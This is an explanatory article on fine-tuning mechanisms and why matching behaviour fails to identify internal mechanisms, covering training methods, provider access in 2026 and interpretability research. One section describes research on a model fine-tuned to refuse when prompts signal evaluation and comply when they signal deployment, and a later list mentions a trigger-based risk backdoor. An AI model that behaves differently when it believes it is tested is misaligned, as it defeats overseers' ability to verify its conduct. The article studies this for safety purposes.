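# Fine-tuned models that behave alike but work differently inside

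## Fine-tuning, and what a customer of a fine-tuning service can see

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Companies use it to make a language model write in a house style, sort documents or refuse certain requests, and researchers use it to produce models with known quirks. It costs far less than training from scratch because the starting model (the model before a given round of fine-tuning) already has most of the abilities the task needs.

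Fine-tuning can produce the same behaviour in several ways. It may change the model only near its output, making certain words more likely regardless of the earlier processing. It may lead the model to use existing features (properties of the text that it represents internally) in situations where it didn't use them before. Or it may build a new circuit, a set of components that together carry out a computation. The mechanism can affect whether the behaviour holds in unusual situations and how easily someone could undo it. But many people fine-tune models through a company's service, which doesn't let them see inside the model.

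### From tokens to logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a long vector of numbers for each one. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write layer k as two additions:

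h′ₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(hₖ₋₁)

hₖ = h′ₖ + MLPₖ(h′ₖ)

Here hₖ is the residual stream after layer k, and the formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector. The attention module (Attn) has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position from the residual stream. For each position, the head compares the query with the keys at that position and earlier ones, weights the corresponding values by how well the keys match, and adds the weighted mixture to the stream. This moves information between positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much wider space, applies a nonlinear function to each number there and projects the result back. Researchers often find that MLP layers transform features and retrieve stored facts.

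After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, the final vector is the original embedding plus the output of every attention and MLP block. Ignoring normalisation, the logit for "Sorry" as the first word of a reply is therefore a sum of one term from the embedding and one from each block. A late block can raise this logit directly, and an early block can raise it by changing what the later blocks compute.

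A user normally sees only text sampled from these numbers, and sampling loses information. At a temperature of 0, which removes randomness, the model always picks the most probable token, so a change in the logits doesn't affect the text if the top token stays the same. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* gives the example of tokens A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and a top-p of 0.5. The model chooses between A and B and never picks C. If training halved C's probability in favour of even less likely tokens, text sampled at that setting would look the same as before.

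### What a training step changes

Each training step computes a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs on a batch of examples are from what the trainer wants. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each trainable weight would affect the loss, and the optimiser then adjusts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The simplest form of this update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate.

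Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its number of layers or heads. The new weights change the activations, the intermediate values that the model computes, on every prompt, including prompts unlike the training data. In the usual methods, the loss depends only on the model's outputs, not on where in the network the changes occur, so two models with matching outputs can work differently inside.

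**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model on prompts paired with the desired replies. The loss is the sum of −log p over the reply's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token, so each training step makes that reply more probable. Google Cloud recommends SFT for strict output formats, classification and tone, with hundreds to thousands of examples. For Gemini models that reason before they answer, the training examples omit the reasoning, and Google advises customers to turn reasoning off or down to the minimum on the tuned task.

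**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** trains a model on prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected reply. For each reply, let Δ be its log-probability under the model in training minus its log-probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting model. The loss is −log σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected)), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and β is a constant that the trainer sets. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two Δs, it can fall while the preferred reply becomes less probable, as long as the rejected reply's log-probability falls by more.

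**Reinforcement learning** replaces the example answers with a grader, which is a program or a second model that scores whatever the model produces. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service samples several replies to each prompt, scores them and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the model never succeeds at the task, there is nothing to reinforce. A grader that checks only the final answer gives the same score whether the reasoning was good or bad. OpenAI tells customers to avoid tasks on which a lucky guess earns the reward, because the model can then reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

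**Low-rank adaptation (LoRA)** restricts which numbers training can change and works with any of these losses. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains an addition BA, called an adapter, where B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r, the rank. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072, less than one per cent. This limits the size of the update, but a trainer can still put adapters in every layer. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* confirms that Google's reinforcement learning service trains LoRA adapters, which lets the company reuse its existing serving infrastructure.

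### What goes in and what comes back

Customers tune a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, through a web page or a programming interface. For supervised tuning of Gemini, the customer uploads a file of examples and may set the number of passes through the data, the size of the adapter and a multiplier on the learning rate. Google suggests leaving these settings at their defaults for a first job. For reinforcement tuning, OpenAI accepts up to 50,000 training prompts, a grader and a few optional settings, and Google lets the customer combine up to 16 weighted reward functions.

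While a supervised job runs, Google plots the loss at each step and the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. If the customer supplies a validation set, it plots both for that set too. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate points in training, and gives each one an address where the customer can send prompts. Once the job ends, the customer can judge the model only by the text it produces, though some services also return log-probabilities, usually for a handful of top tokens at each position. Log-probabilities show small shifts that can't be seen in sampled text, but they still describe only the model's output.

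In this setting, the customer can call a checkpoint but can't open it as a file. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* states that the checkpoints of Nova, Amazon's family of closed models, go into storage that the service manages. The customer sees neither the weights nor the activations.

Often the customer does not know the update method either. A provider does not have to disclose whether a job changes every weight or only an adapter, or which layers the adapter is in. In 2024, OpenAI offered additional hyperparameters and various parameter-efficient methods only to customers who worked directly with its staff (*Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program*). OpenAI also runs each training file through an automated safety screen before using it. If a service drops flagged examples without listing them, the customer no longer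 knows exactly what the model trained on.

### Four levels of access

| Access | What an investigator can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Send prompts; read text and sometimes log-probabilities | Any change to the model, and everything inside it |
| Fine-tuning | Also submit training data, compare the model before and after, and train it further | Activations and weights |
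| Activations | Record internal vectors while the model runs, and sometimes alter them | The weights; often also the right to train |
| Weights | Run, train, alter and compare models freely | The developer's own training data and records, unless published |

Barez and colleagues define behavioural study as treating the model as a black box and working with input–output pairs from a finite test set. This describes query access well. Fine-tuning access is a little better, because the customer can also run experiments on the model. Google allows further training of an already tuned model, so a customer could train in a behaviour, then train against it and count the examples needed to remove it, all without seeing inside the model.

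Developers can grant access to fine-tuning or to activations without granting the other. A fine-tuning customer can train the model but see no activations, while an outside auditor might read activations through a developer's own tools without permission to train anything. Weight access includes the other three levels and also allows model diffing, which compares two related models' activations or weights to find what changed between them.

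Barez and colleagues consider examining a model's internals most necessary for tasks such as showing that a capability is absent, since behavioural tests can only confirm that one is present. They also caution that internal explanations are often incomplete, because an investigator may find one pathway that causes a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

### Which services remain in December 2026

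Fine-tuning access to closed models has shrunk over the past year, mostly because of OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it stopped new jobs for organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. It scheduled o4-mini, the only model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. After January, outside researchers will be unable to repeat published training experiments through OpenAI's self-serve platform.

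Google still sells fine-tuning. In late November 2026, its documentation listed supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning for Gemini models, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the model for reinforcement tuning.

Amazon does too, though for fewer models than its documentation lists. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, a guide to the company's model-hosting service, lists four closed Nova text models (Nova 2 Lite, Lite, Micro and Pro), Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and several of Meta's Llama models. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Haiku reached the end of its life on 10 September 2026 in the only region where customers could tune it, and the Llama 3.2 models were retired in July. Llama 3.1 and 3.3 moved to "Legacy" status on 30 September, so AWS no longer accepts new tuning jobs for them. For reinforcement tuning, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement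 fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models.

Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, probably still serves some existing fine-tuning customers, but its notices do not show whether a new customer can tune a closed OpenAI model there in December. In February 2026, davevoutila (2026) announced on the company's blog, in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, that current customers could keep training those two models. In April, Microsoft (2026) was still opening o4-mini reinforcement tuning to more regions. Both announcements came before OpenAI's wind-down, and Microsoft's schedule at the time had the gpt-4.1 family retiring from Azure on 14 October 2026.

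Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, avoid most of these restrictions. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one, fine-tune it and keep all the weights from before and after. Hosted services also fine-tune open-weight models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced support for versions of gpt-oss, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama, with a choice of SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Some services return the trained weights, or the LoRA adapter, as a file. If a service keeps the weights, the customer can still run comparable training elsewhere from the same public starting model, which is impossible with Gemini or Nova. Most published experiments on the insides of fine-tuned models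 therefore use open-weight models, and whether their results hold for closed models has to be inferred.

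## Why matching behaviour does not identify a mechanism

A customer of a fine-tuning service can observe a tuned model's outputs and how they change after further training. Several mechanisms, meaning internal computations that cause a behaviour, may fit everything the customer observes. If a claim about the model is true under some of those mechanisms and false under others, the customer cannot tell from these observations whether the claim is true, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

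The argument applies only to claims that are true under some of the remaining mechanisms and false under others. Suppose a model refuses 500 harmful prompts in a test. Every mechanism that fits the test implies those 500 refusals, so a customer can rely on them without knowing how the model works. But whether the model would also refuse a harmful prompt in another language, or keep refusing after a little retraining, may depend on which mechanism it uses.

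Two models that agree on every prompt in a test set may still differ on other inputs, in which case a well-chosen new prompt will tell them apart. If they agree on every possible input, which takes a mathematical argument to establish, no prompt can distinguish them, and an investigator has to train the models further or look inside them.

### Four ways to learn to refuse

Imagine a model that computes a score for each prompt and refuses when the score exceeds 2. Before fine-tuning, the score equals r, a feature that is 1 for harmful prompts and 0 for all others, so the model never refuses. Someone then trains it to refuse, using harmful prompts that all happen to contain a word from a short list.

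Training could raise the score in at least four ways. Model A adds 3 on every prompt, a change near the output. Model B multiplies r by 4, so it uses an existing feature more strongly. Model C adds 3 whenever a listed word appears, which gives an existing word feature a new use. Model D has a small new circuit in which a new component m copies r, and the score becomes r + 3m. In the table, w is 1 if a listed word appears and 0 otherwise.

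| Prompt | A: r + 3 | B: 4r | C: r + 3w | D: r + 3m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a listed word | 4, refuses | 4, refuses | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Harmful, no listed word | 4, refuses | 4, refuses | 1, answers | 4, refuses |
| Harmless, with a listed word | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 3, refuses | 0, answers |
| Harmless, no listed word | 3, refuses | 0, answers | 0, answers | 0, answers |

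All four models pass a test made of prompts like the training data, but a customer can identify A and C with two prompts that contain none of the listed words. If the prompt is harmless, only A refuses it, because A refuses everything. If the prompt is harmful, only C answers it.

In practice the customer has to guess which prompts to try, and more data of the same kind will not help. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove this limit on data for systems made of on/off rules. If m combinations of inputs never occur in the data, 2^m sets of rules fit the data perfectly. With 20 missing combinations, that is more than a million. On inputs altered by an experimenter, any method that learns only from such data has a worst-case error of at least half the highest rate at which two of these sets of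 rules disagree, however much data it has.

The researchers also found the effect in image classifiers. They trained ordinary networks on 60,000 images of three coloured digits, in which the ink's hue varied with the digit's size. The networks made no errors on held-out images. But when the researchers edited one digit at a time, the networks' outputs differed from labels based on the digits' shapes for 26% of the edits. Labels based on hue differed from the shape-based labels equally often, so the networks may well have been using colour.

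These edits are inputs, so someone without access to the network's internals could try them too. Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a procedure that repeatedly picks an edit on which the remaining candidate explanations disagree, then discards those that predicted the result incorrectly. It needed an average of 13.6 edits per image before all the remaining candidates agreed on every edit within a set limit. The procedure's guarantee holds only if the true explanation was among the original candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, the procedure could issue worthless certificates without warning, and 20 extra random interventions refuted 69% of them. Nobody has a complete list of candidate mechanisms for a large language model, so a customer who can distinguish between A, B and C still can't be sure that any of them is correct.

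### What alignment tests can verify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes a similar argument about safety testing. Take two hypotheses about a model, for example that it always follows its safety rules, and that it follows them only when a conversation looks like a test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the model only on a finite set of interactions.
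- The model's behaviour can depend on some signal correlated with being tested.
- There are two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour on every tested interaction and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no decision rule that uses only the test results can tell the two hypotheses apart.

The proof is correct, but most of its conclusion follows from the assumption that such a pair exists. A test can't separate two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour throughout it. The signal isn't really necessary for the proof either, since Model C has no way of detecting a test and still agrees with B on one set of prompts and differs on another. The proof's practical importance depends on whether a real model is likely to have such a counterpart for the tests that people actually run.

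Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight chat model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a refusal label when the system prompt (the operator's instructions at the start of a conversation) indicated an evaluation, and a compliance label when it indicated deployment. With the system prompts used in training, it gave the correct label on every held-out request, so a tester who used only the evaluation prompt would have seen only refusal labels.

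The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce this kind of behaviour with little data, but it is much weaker evidence that testers would miss it. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts while keeping their meaning, the model gave the correct label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases and no valid label in about two thirds. A tester who tried a few paraphrases would have noticed that something was wrong. The model had learned to print labels in response to particular wording, which falls far short of hiding its conduct across realistic conversations.

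Finite testing can still support a statistical claim about untested prompts if the evaluator draws test prompts at random from real use. If a model fails on none of 300 independent prompts, its failure rate on that kind of traffic is below 1% with 95% confidence. This works only if the model behaves the same way in testing as in deployment. Santos-Grueiro derives an upper bound of √(2I) on the total variation distance (which runs from 0 to 1) between behaviour in the two settings, where I is the information that the model's context carries about which setting it is in. If I is zero, behaviour in both settings must have the same distribution. An evaluator who can make tests look like ordinary use can therefore learn a good deal about how often a model misbehaves.

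The frequency of a behaviour does not identify what produces it. Even a record of a model's replies to every possible prompt would not distinguish B from D.

### Models that agree on every input

In model D, m always equals r, so r + 3m equals 4r. The two models give the same score on every prompt, so no set of queries can distinguish them.

An intervention can distinguish B from D. Suppose an engineer deletes r after the model has computed m. B's score on a harmful prompt falls to 0, so B answers, while D's falls only to 3, so D still refuses. The customer cannot check from outside whether a model would still refuse after this deletion.

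Researchers can build such pairs from real networks. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses several changes that preserve a network's function exactly. One is to duplicate a neuron in a hidden layer and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that together they have the same effect as the original. Model D uses the same principle, but its two copies carry weights of 1 and 3. Another change is to insert neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Someone who looked only at what these extra neurons respond to could mistake them for part of the mechanism.

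Outputs can sometimes reveal a network's weights, however. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) studied plain feed-forward networks whose neurons apply ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For many of these networks, an outsider can recover the weights from queries alone, except for two kinds of change that don't affect the output. One is reordering the neurons within a layer, and the other is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor. Some networks, such as those with a duplicated neuron, can be changed in other ways without affecting the output. The method is far from anything a fine-tuning customer could do with text sampled from a transformer that has billions of weights.

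### What further training reveals

Further training can separate some models that agree on every input.

The model f(x) = uvx has two weights. Its first layer multiplies the input by v, and its last layer multiplies the result by u. Any two weights whose product is 1 give f(x) = x, so the pairs (1, 1), (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) define the same function. If we train each of these models for one step to output 0 at x = 1, with the loss f²/2 and a learning rate of 0.005, then f starts at 1 and the gradient is fv for u and fu for v.

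| Starting (u, v) | (u, v) after one step | Output at x = 1 after one step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.995, 0.995) | 0.990 |
| (10, 0.1) | (9.9995, 0.05) | 0.500 |
| (0.1, 10) | (0.05, 9.9995) | 0.500 |

For a small step, the output changes by about −ηf(u² + v²), where η is the learning rate. The sum u² + v² is 2 for the balanced model and 100.01 for each of the other two, so a customer could see at once that the same step halves the output of those two but barely changes the balanced model's.

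But the customer could not tell (10, 0.1) from (0.1, 10). With (10, 0.1), training halves the first-layer weight and hardly changes the last-layer weight, while with (0.1, 10) it does the reverse. Swapping u and v changes neither the function nor the update rule, as long as both weights have the same learning rate. The two models therefore give the same outputs after any number of further training steps on any data they share, so the customer can't find out from the outputs whether the change happened near the last layer. Reading the value passed between the layers would settle it, since at x = 1 this value falls from 0.1 to 0.05 in the (10, 0.1) model and stays close to 10 in the other.

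Networks that compute the same function can train differently. *Path-SGD* (2015) gave an example of two such networks that compute very different functions after a single update. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) explains the effect through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the two-weight model, the kernel is (u² + v²)xx′ for inputs x and x′. Rescaling the weights changes the kernel, and therefore how the model responds to training, without changing the function. By rescaling a network's initial weights, Lebeurrier and colleagues reached the same accuracy on an image-recognition benchmark in two thirds of the usual training time.

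The same arithmetic applies to the refusal models. If training can adjust every multiplier in them, a very small step on a harmful prompt lowers D's score about 11 times as fast as B's, because D has three weights that affect its score and B has one. But B could also produce its factor of 4 with two successive weights of about 3.05 and 1.31, and it would then respond at the same initial rate as D. A customer who saw the faster response could not tell whether it came from a second copy of the feature or from the scale of the weights. The problem also arises in large language models. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that weight changes that preserve a model's outputs can make later fine-tuning very slow, so a slow response need not mean that the model learned a different mechanism.

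Richer training data can sometimes reveal a difference between models that otherwise behave alike. The two-weight model takes a single number as input. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) studied neurons with several inputs, which have a direction (the combination of inputs they respond to) as well as a strength. Swapping the sizes of a neuron's input and output weights doesn't affect how fast its strength changes, but does affect how fast its direction turns. For sizes of 10 and 0.1, Wang's equations imply that the neuron with the large output weight turns 10,000 times as fast. Training data that required a new direction would therefore expose the difference, at least to someone who knew that the model was a single neuron of this type.

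Wang also describes networks that match in function before and after training but differ in which neurons learn the target feature. Each network had eight neurons, which all began with the same direction and made the same contribution to the output. When the neurons' weights also had the same relative scale, all eight learned the feature and shared it equally. When one neuron had a large output weight relative to its input weight and the other seven had the reverse, that neuron learned the feature alone and the others' contributions shrank to zero. Comparing only the networks' functions before and after training would not have distinguished these two cases.

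### How much evidence an experiment can give

The examples so far are all-or-nothing, but most real experiments are noisy. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, offer a general theory of how much an experiment can establish about a mechanism. They start with a claim, such as that refusal survives the loss of r, and a list of actions open to the experimenter, such as sending a prompt or altering an activation. A certificate is a rule for asserting the claim that has at most a probability α of asserting it when it is false. Whether a certificate can succeed depends on a quantity that they call the information distance:

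D*(θ) = max over w of inf over θ′ of Σₐ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′))

θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. The weight wₐ is the share of trials spent on action a, and Pₐ is the distribution of outcomes from that action. The KL divergence measures how much evidence an average trial provides for θ over θ′. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials among the actions as well as possible.

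If D* is zero, the experimenter can certify the true claim with probability at most α, the permitted rate of false alarms, no matter how much data they collect. If D* is positive, an experimenter who wants to be sure of certifying the true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, which is about 300 trials for an error rate of 5% and a D* of 0.01. For models B and D, D* is zero if the experimenter can only send prompts, and positive if the experimenter can also delete r.

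He and colleagues construct two systems whose behaviour gives no evidence of which mechanism produced it. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units, each of which takes input from the other three. The other is a chain in which each unit makes a noisy copy of the one before it. In both systems, the output after two updates matches the input with a probability of 0.578, whatever state the rest of the system started in. But their integrated information is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. This quantity, which comes from a theory of consciousness, measures how much of its causal power a system loses when it is cut at its weakest point.

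The two systems' outputs match only at that response time, and they differ after one update or three. Recording a single interior unit also distinguishes the systems, giving odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right one after about 17 trials. Although this equivalence is limited, He and colleagues prove that for any fixed response time, every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward counterpart with the same behaviour and no integrated information.

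They built those pairs by hand. To see what training produces, they separately trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of ones in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then ran each network on two sequences and replaced the activations of some units in the first run with those from the second. If the network then gave the correct answer for the second sequence, those units carried the relevant information. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

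Networks with perfect accuracy can therefore have circuits of different sizes. But the researchers trained these networks separately rather than fine-tuning them from one model. A shared starting model might make the results more alike, because each run would begin with the same features and circuits. The number of units counted in a circuit also depends on the cut-off. In one network, the circuit shrank from four units to three during training because the best set of three rose just above the 90% cut-off.

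The same is true of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The original model needed three attention heads to pass the 90% threshold on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Another group trained five models of the same design from different random starts, and each needed only two heads. But in two of those five, the best pair of heads succeeded just 90.5% and 90.7% of the time, so they would also need three heads if the threshold were 95%. A difference of one head can therefore reflect a fairly small difference in how the model works.

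Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, provide a clearer case of different algorithms producing similar behaviour, because they wrote the algorithms themselves. They hand-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list, and two used counts to detect duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 models were more than 96% accurate. A score of how well the variants' internal representations matched averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. This shows that a fairly simple task can have several quite different solutions, although these were written by hand rather than learned in training.

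Researchers with access to a model's activations can test claims about its circuits with little effort. He et al. preregistered 223 such claims about seven chat models and certified 220 of them by intervening on the models' attention heads. They certified claims about a refusal mechanism in the same way.

### Whether a hidden difference matters

If B and D give the same output on every prompt, then for some purposes the difference between them doesn't matter. A company that serves the model unchanged and cares only about its replies has no reason to prefer D to B. Other internal differences, such as the order of the neurons in a layer, matter for almost no purpose and should not count as different mechanisms.

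People often change models after testing them. They compress a model to cut running costs, fine-tune it again for another task, or suppress a feature that causes trouble elsewhere. If one of these changes removes r, B stops refusing while D continues to refuse, so the difference between them now shows in ordinary behaviour. Similarly, equivalent models of the form f(x) = uvx behave differently after one more training step. These cases matter to anyone who wants to know how robust or reversible a trained behaviour is.

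The objection is useful because it requires anyone who says that two models work differently to be able to name an input, an intervention or a kind of further training that would produce different results. If none exists, the objection succeeds. But it fails for models that agree only on a test set. For example, A refuses harmless requests and C answers harmful ones, and users will eventually encounter both.

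### Whether training favours simple mechanisms

There is a sensible probabilistic argument that most of these alternatives are too contrived to worry about. Gradient descent makes many small changes to an existing model, so it should usually produce something simple, and it would be odd for it to copy a feature when it could just increase a weight. Everyone who trusts a tested model on a new prompt relies on a similar argument, because without one, no finite test would provide evidence about the next prompt.

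But the simplest mechanism may not be the one the trainer wanted. Model A is arguably the simplest of the four, because training only has to change one constant. If the training data contain only harmful prompts, A fits them perfectly but refuses every other prompt too. The digit example from Khanzadeh and colleagues, in which the model tracked colour, is probably another case, as hue may have been easier to learn than shape.

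Which change counts as simple also depends on weights the customer cannot see. In the two-weight model, the same training step mostly changes either the first layer or the last, depending on how the starting model divided its scale between them. The customer cannot work out which of the two occurred from a general preference for small changes. In the recurrent networks of He and colleagues, the same design, task and training procedure produced circuits of three different sizes, so any preference in training was too weak to select one.

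Santos-Grueiro responds to the objection by pointing out that standard fine-tuning on a small dataset was enough to teach a model to behave differently under evaluation. I don't think this is enough to answer the objection.

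## Changes near the output and constant shifts

The simplest change that fine-tuning could make is a constant shift, as in Model A, the imaginary model that refuses by adding 3 to its score on every prompt. A transformer could do the equivalent by adding the same vector to its residual stream on every prompt. When researchers add such a vector themselves, they call it a steering vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats it as a change to a layer's bias, the constant that the layer adds to its result.

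People often call changes like this shallow, but the word has at least three meanings. It can mean that the change is in the last layers or the output matrix, so most of the model's processing stays the same. It can mean that the change has low rank, so it writes to only a few directions in the activations of a layer, which may be anywhere in the model. It can also mean that the change affects only the first few tokens of a response (see the section on depth). A change can be shallow in one sense and not in another. For example, a rank-1 adapter can be in the first layer, and a retrained output matrix can have full rank. A constant shift is more restricted than a low-rank change, because the model adds the same vector, in the same amount, on every input.

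### What an added vector does to the logits

Let h be the residual stream after the last layer and U the output matrix. Ignoring normalisation, the logits are Uh. Adding a vector v just before the output matrix gives

U(h + v) = Uh + Uv

so each token's logit moves by the same amount on every prompt.

The replies can still depend on the prompt. Suppose Uv raises the logit of "Sorry" by 3 relative to "Sure". This multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by e³, or about 20. On a prompt where the odds were 1 to 4, they become 5 to 1 and the model starts to refuse, but where they were 1 to 1,000, they become 1 to 50 and the model still answers. Someone who sees only the text could mistake this constant shift for a policy of refusing selectively.

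A customer who can get log-probabilities from both the starting model and the tuned one can partly test whether training only added a constant just before the output matrix. If it did, the log-odds between any two tokens should shift by about the same amount on every prompt (normalisation makes this approximate). Widely varying shifts would rule this mechanism out, but equal shifts would not confirm it, because changes in earlier layers could produce them too.

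If we add v before another block, that block computes F(h + v) instead of F(h), where F is everything the block adds to the stream. The stream after the block changes by

v + F(h + v) − F(h)

and the last two terms depend on h. Take an MLP neuron that outputs ReLU(x − 1), and suppose v raises x by 0.5. On a prompt where x is 2, the neuron's output rises from 1 to 1.5. Where x is 0, the output stays at 0. Attention can have the same effect. If v changes the query at one position so that it matches the key of a particular word, it may matter a great deal when that word is in the prompt and hardly at all otherwise.

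What a LoRA adapter adds to a layer's output can vary with the input, even before later layers process it. At rank 1, the adapter adds b(a·z), where z is the layer's input and a and b are trained vectors. The direction b is fixed, but its scale, a·z, can differ from token to token. The adapter acts as a constant shift only if a·z stays about the same across tokens.

### How much a change at the output can do

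Retraining the output matrix is more flexible than adding a constant, because the new term, ΔUh, depends on the final residual stream. But the earlier layers still process any text exactly as before. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, used this restriction to measure how far a change at the output could reproduce the effects of chat training. They froze every layer of the pretrained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and trained only an addition to the output matrix, so that the models would imitate the output probabilities of the official chat versions.

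The modified models matched the chat models on tests of harmful and toxic replies. On average, they recovered 58% of the chat models' gain on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests factual accuracy. The improvement in maths shows that the models had not simply learned to refuse everything, as Model A did. In one example, a modified model laid out a shopping problem step by step, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

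A model may therefore be able to learn to refuse harmful requests by changing only its output matrix, if its final residual stream already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. But this does not show that the Llama 2 chat models refuse this way, because Chen and colleagues trained a new model to imitate those models.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on maths problems to train a single constant vector added after the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with everything else frozen. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 14.3% to 29.4%, compared with 43.8% after full training. The vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the original model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,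 the vector favoured "Step" and closed much less of the gap to full training.

A vector added one layer earlier worked better in both models. In the Qwen model, much of its effect came through the last MLP. The researchers used cosine similarity to track how vectors added at earlier layers spread through that model. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. One layer after the researchers added a vector, the shift at each token had a similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. The similarity fell over the following layers but stayed above 0.3, as the initially constant shift came to vary with the token.

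Ordinary fine-tuning tends to change the last layers most, but this does not show that they contain the mechanism. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that the weight change in OLMo2-13B, an open model, grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last. Yet the smaller OLMo2-1B scored 13.5% on GSM8K with adapters only in the last fifth of its layers, compared with 19% with adapters in every layer. OLMo2-7B scored 37.5% with adapters in one middle fifth of its layers, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. The number of trainable weights was about the same in each comparison.

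These results show where training works best, which may differ from where an existing fine-tune made its important changes. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) tested where those changes were by restoring a fine-tuned model's original weights four layers at a time. For four of the five training sets, restoring the lowest four layers cut the score to between 3 and 22, while restoring any other four left it at 47 or more. For the fifth, the last four layers mattered most. This test may exaggerate the role of the lowest layers, because restoring them gives every later layer inputs it did not have during training. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a change that lies only near the output. So is the finding in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) that middle layers carried most of the difference that post-training made to how two models follow cues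 in a prompt.

### Out-of-context reasoning from a single vector

Out-of-context reasoning is a model's use of information that its training data only implied, on prompts unlike that data. A model that has learned the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may, for example, later identify it as Tokyo. This can look like the work of an elaborate new mechanism. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found a simpler explanation for several cases. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, on four tasks from earlier research:

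- **Risk:** The model learns to choose the risky option, or the safe one, in a range of scenarios. The test asks it to describe its own attitude to risk.
- **Risk backdoor:** The model learns to choose the risky option only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The test asks whether it has such a trigger.
- **Locations:** The model learns distances and directions from a city with a codename. The test asks for the city's real name and facts about it.
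- **Functions:** The model learns the outputs of a function with a codename, such as 3x + 2. The test asks it to describe the function in words or code.

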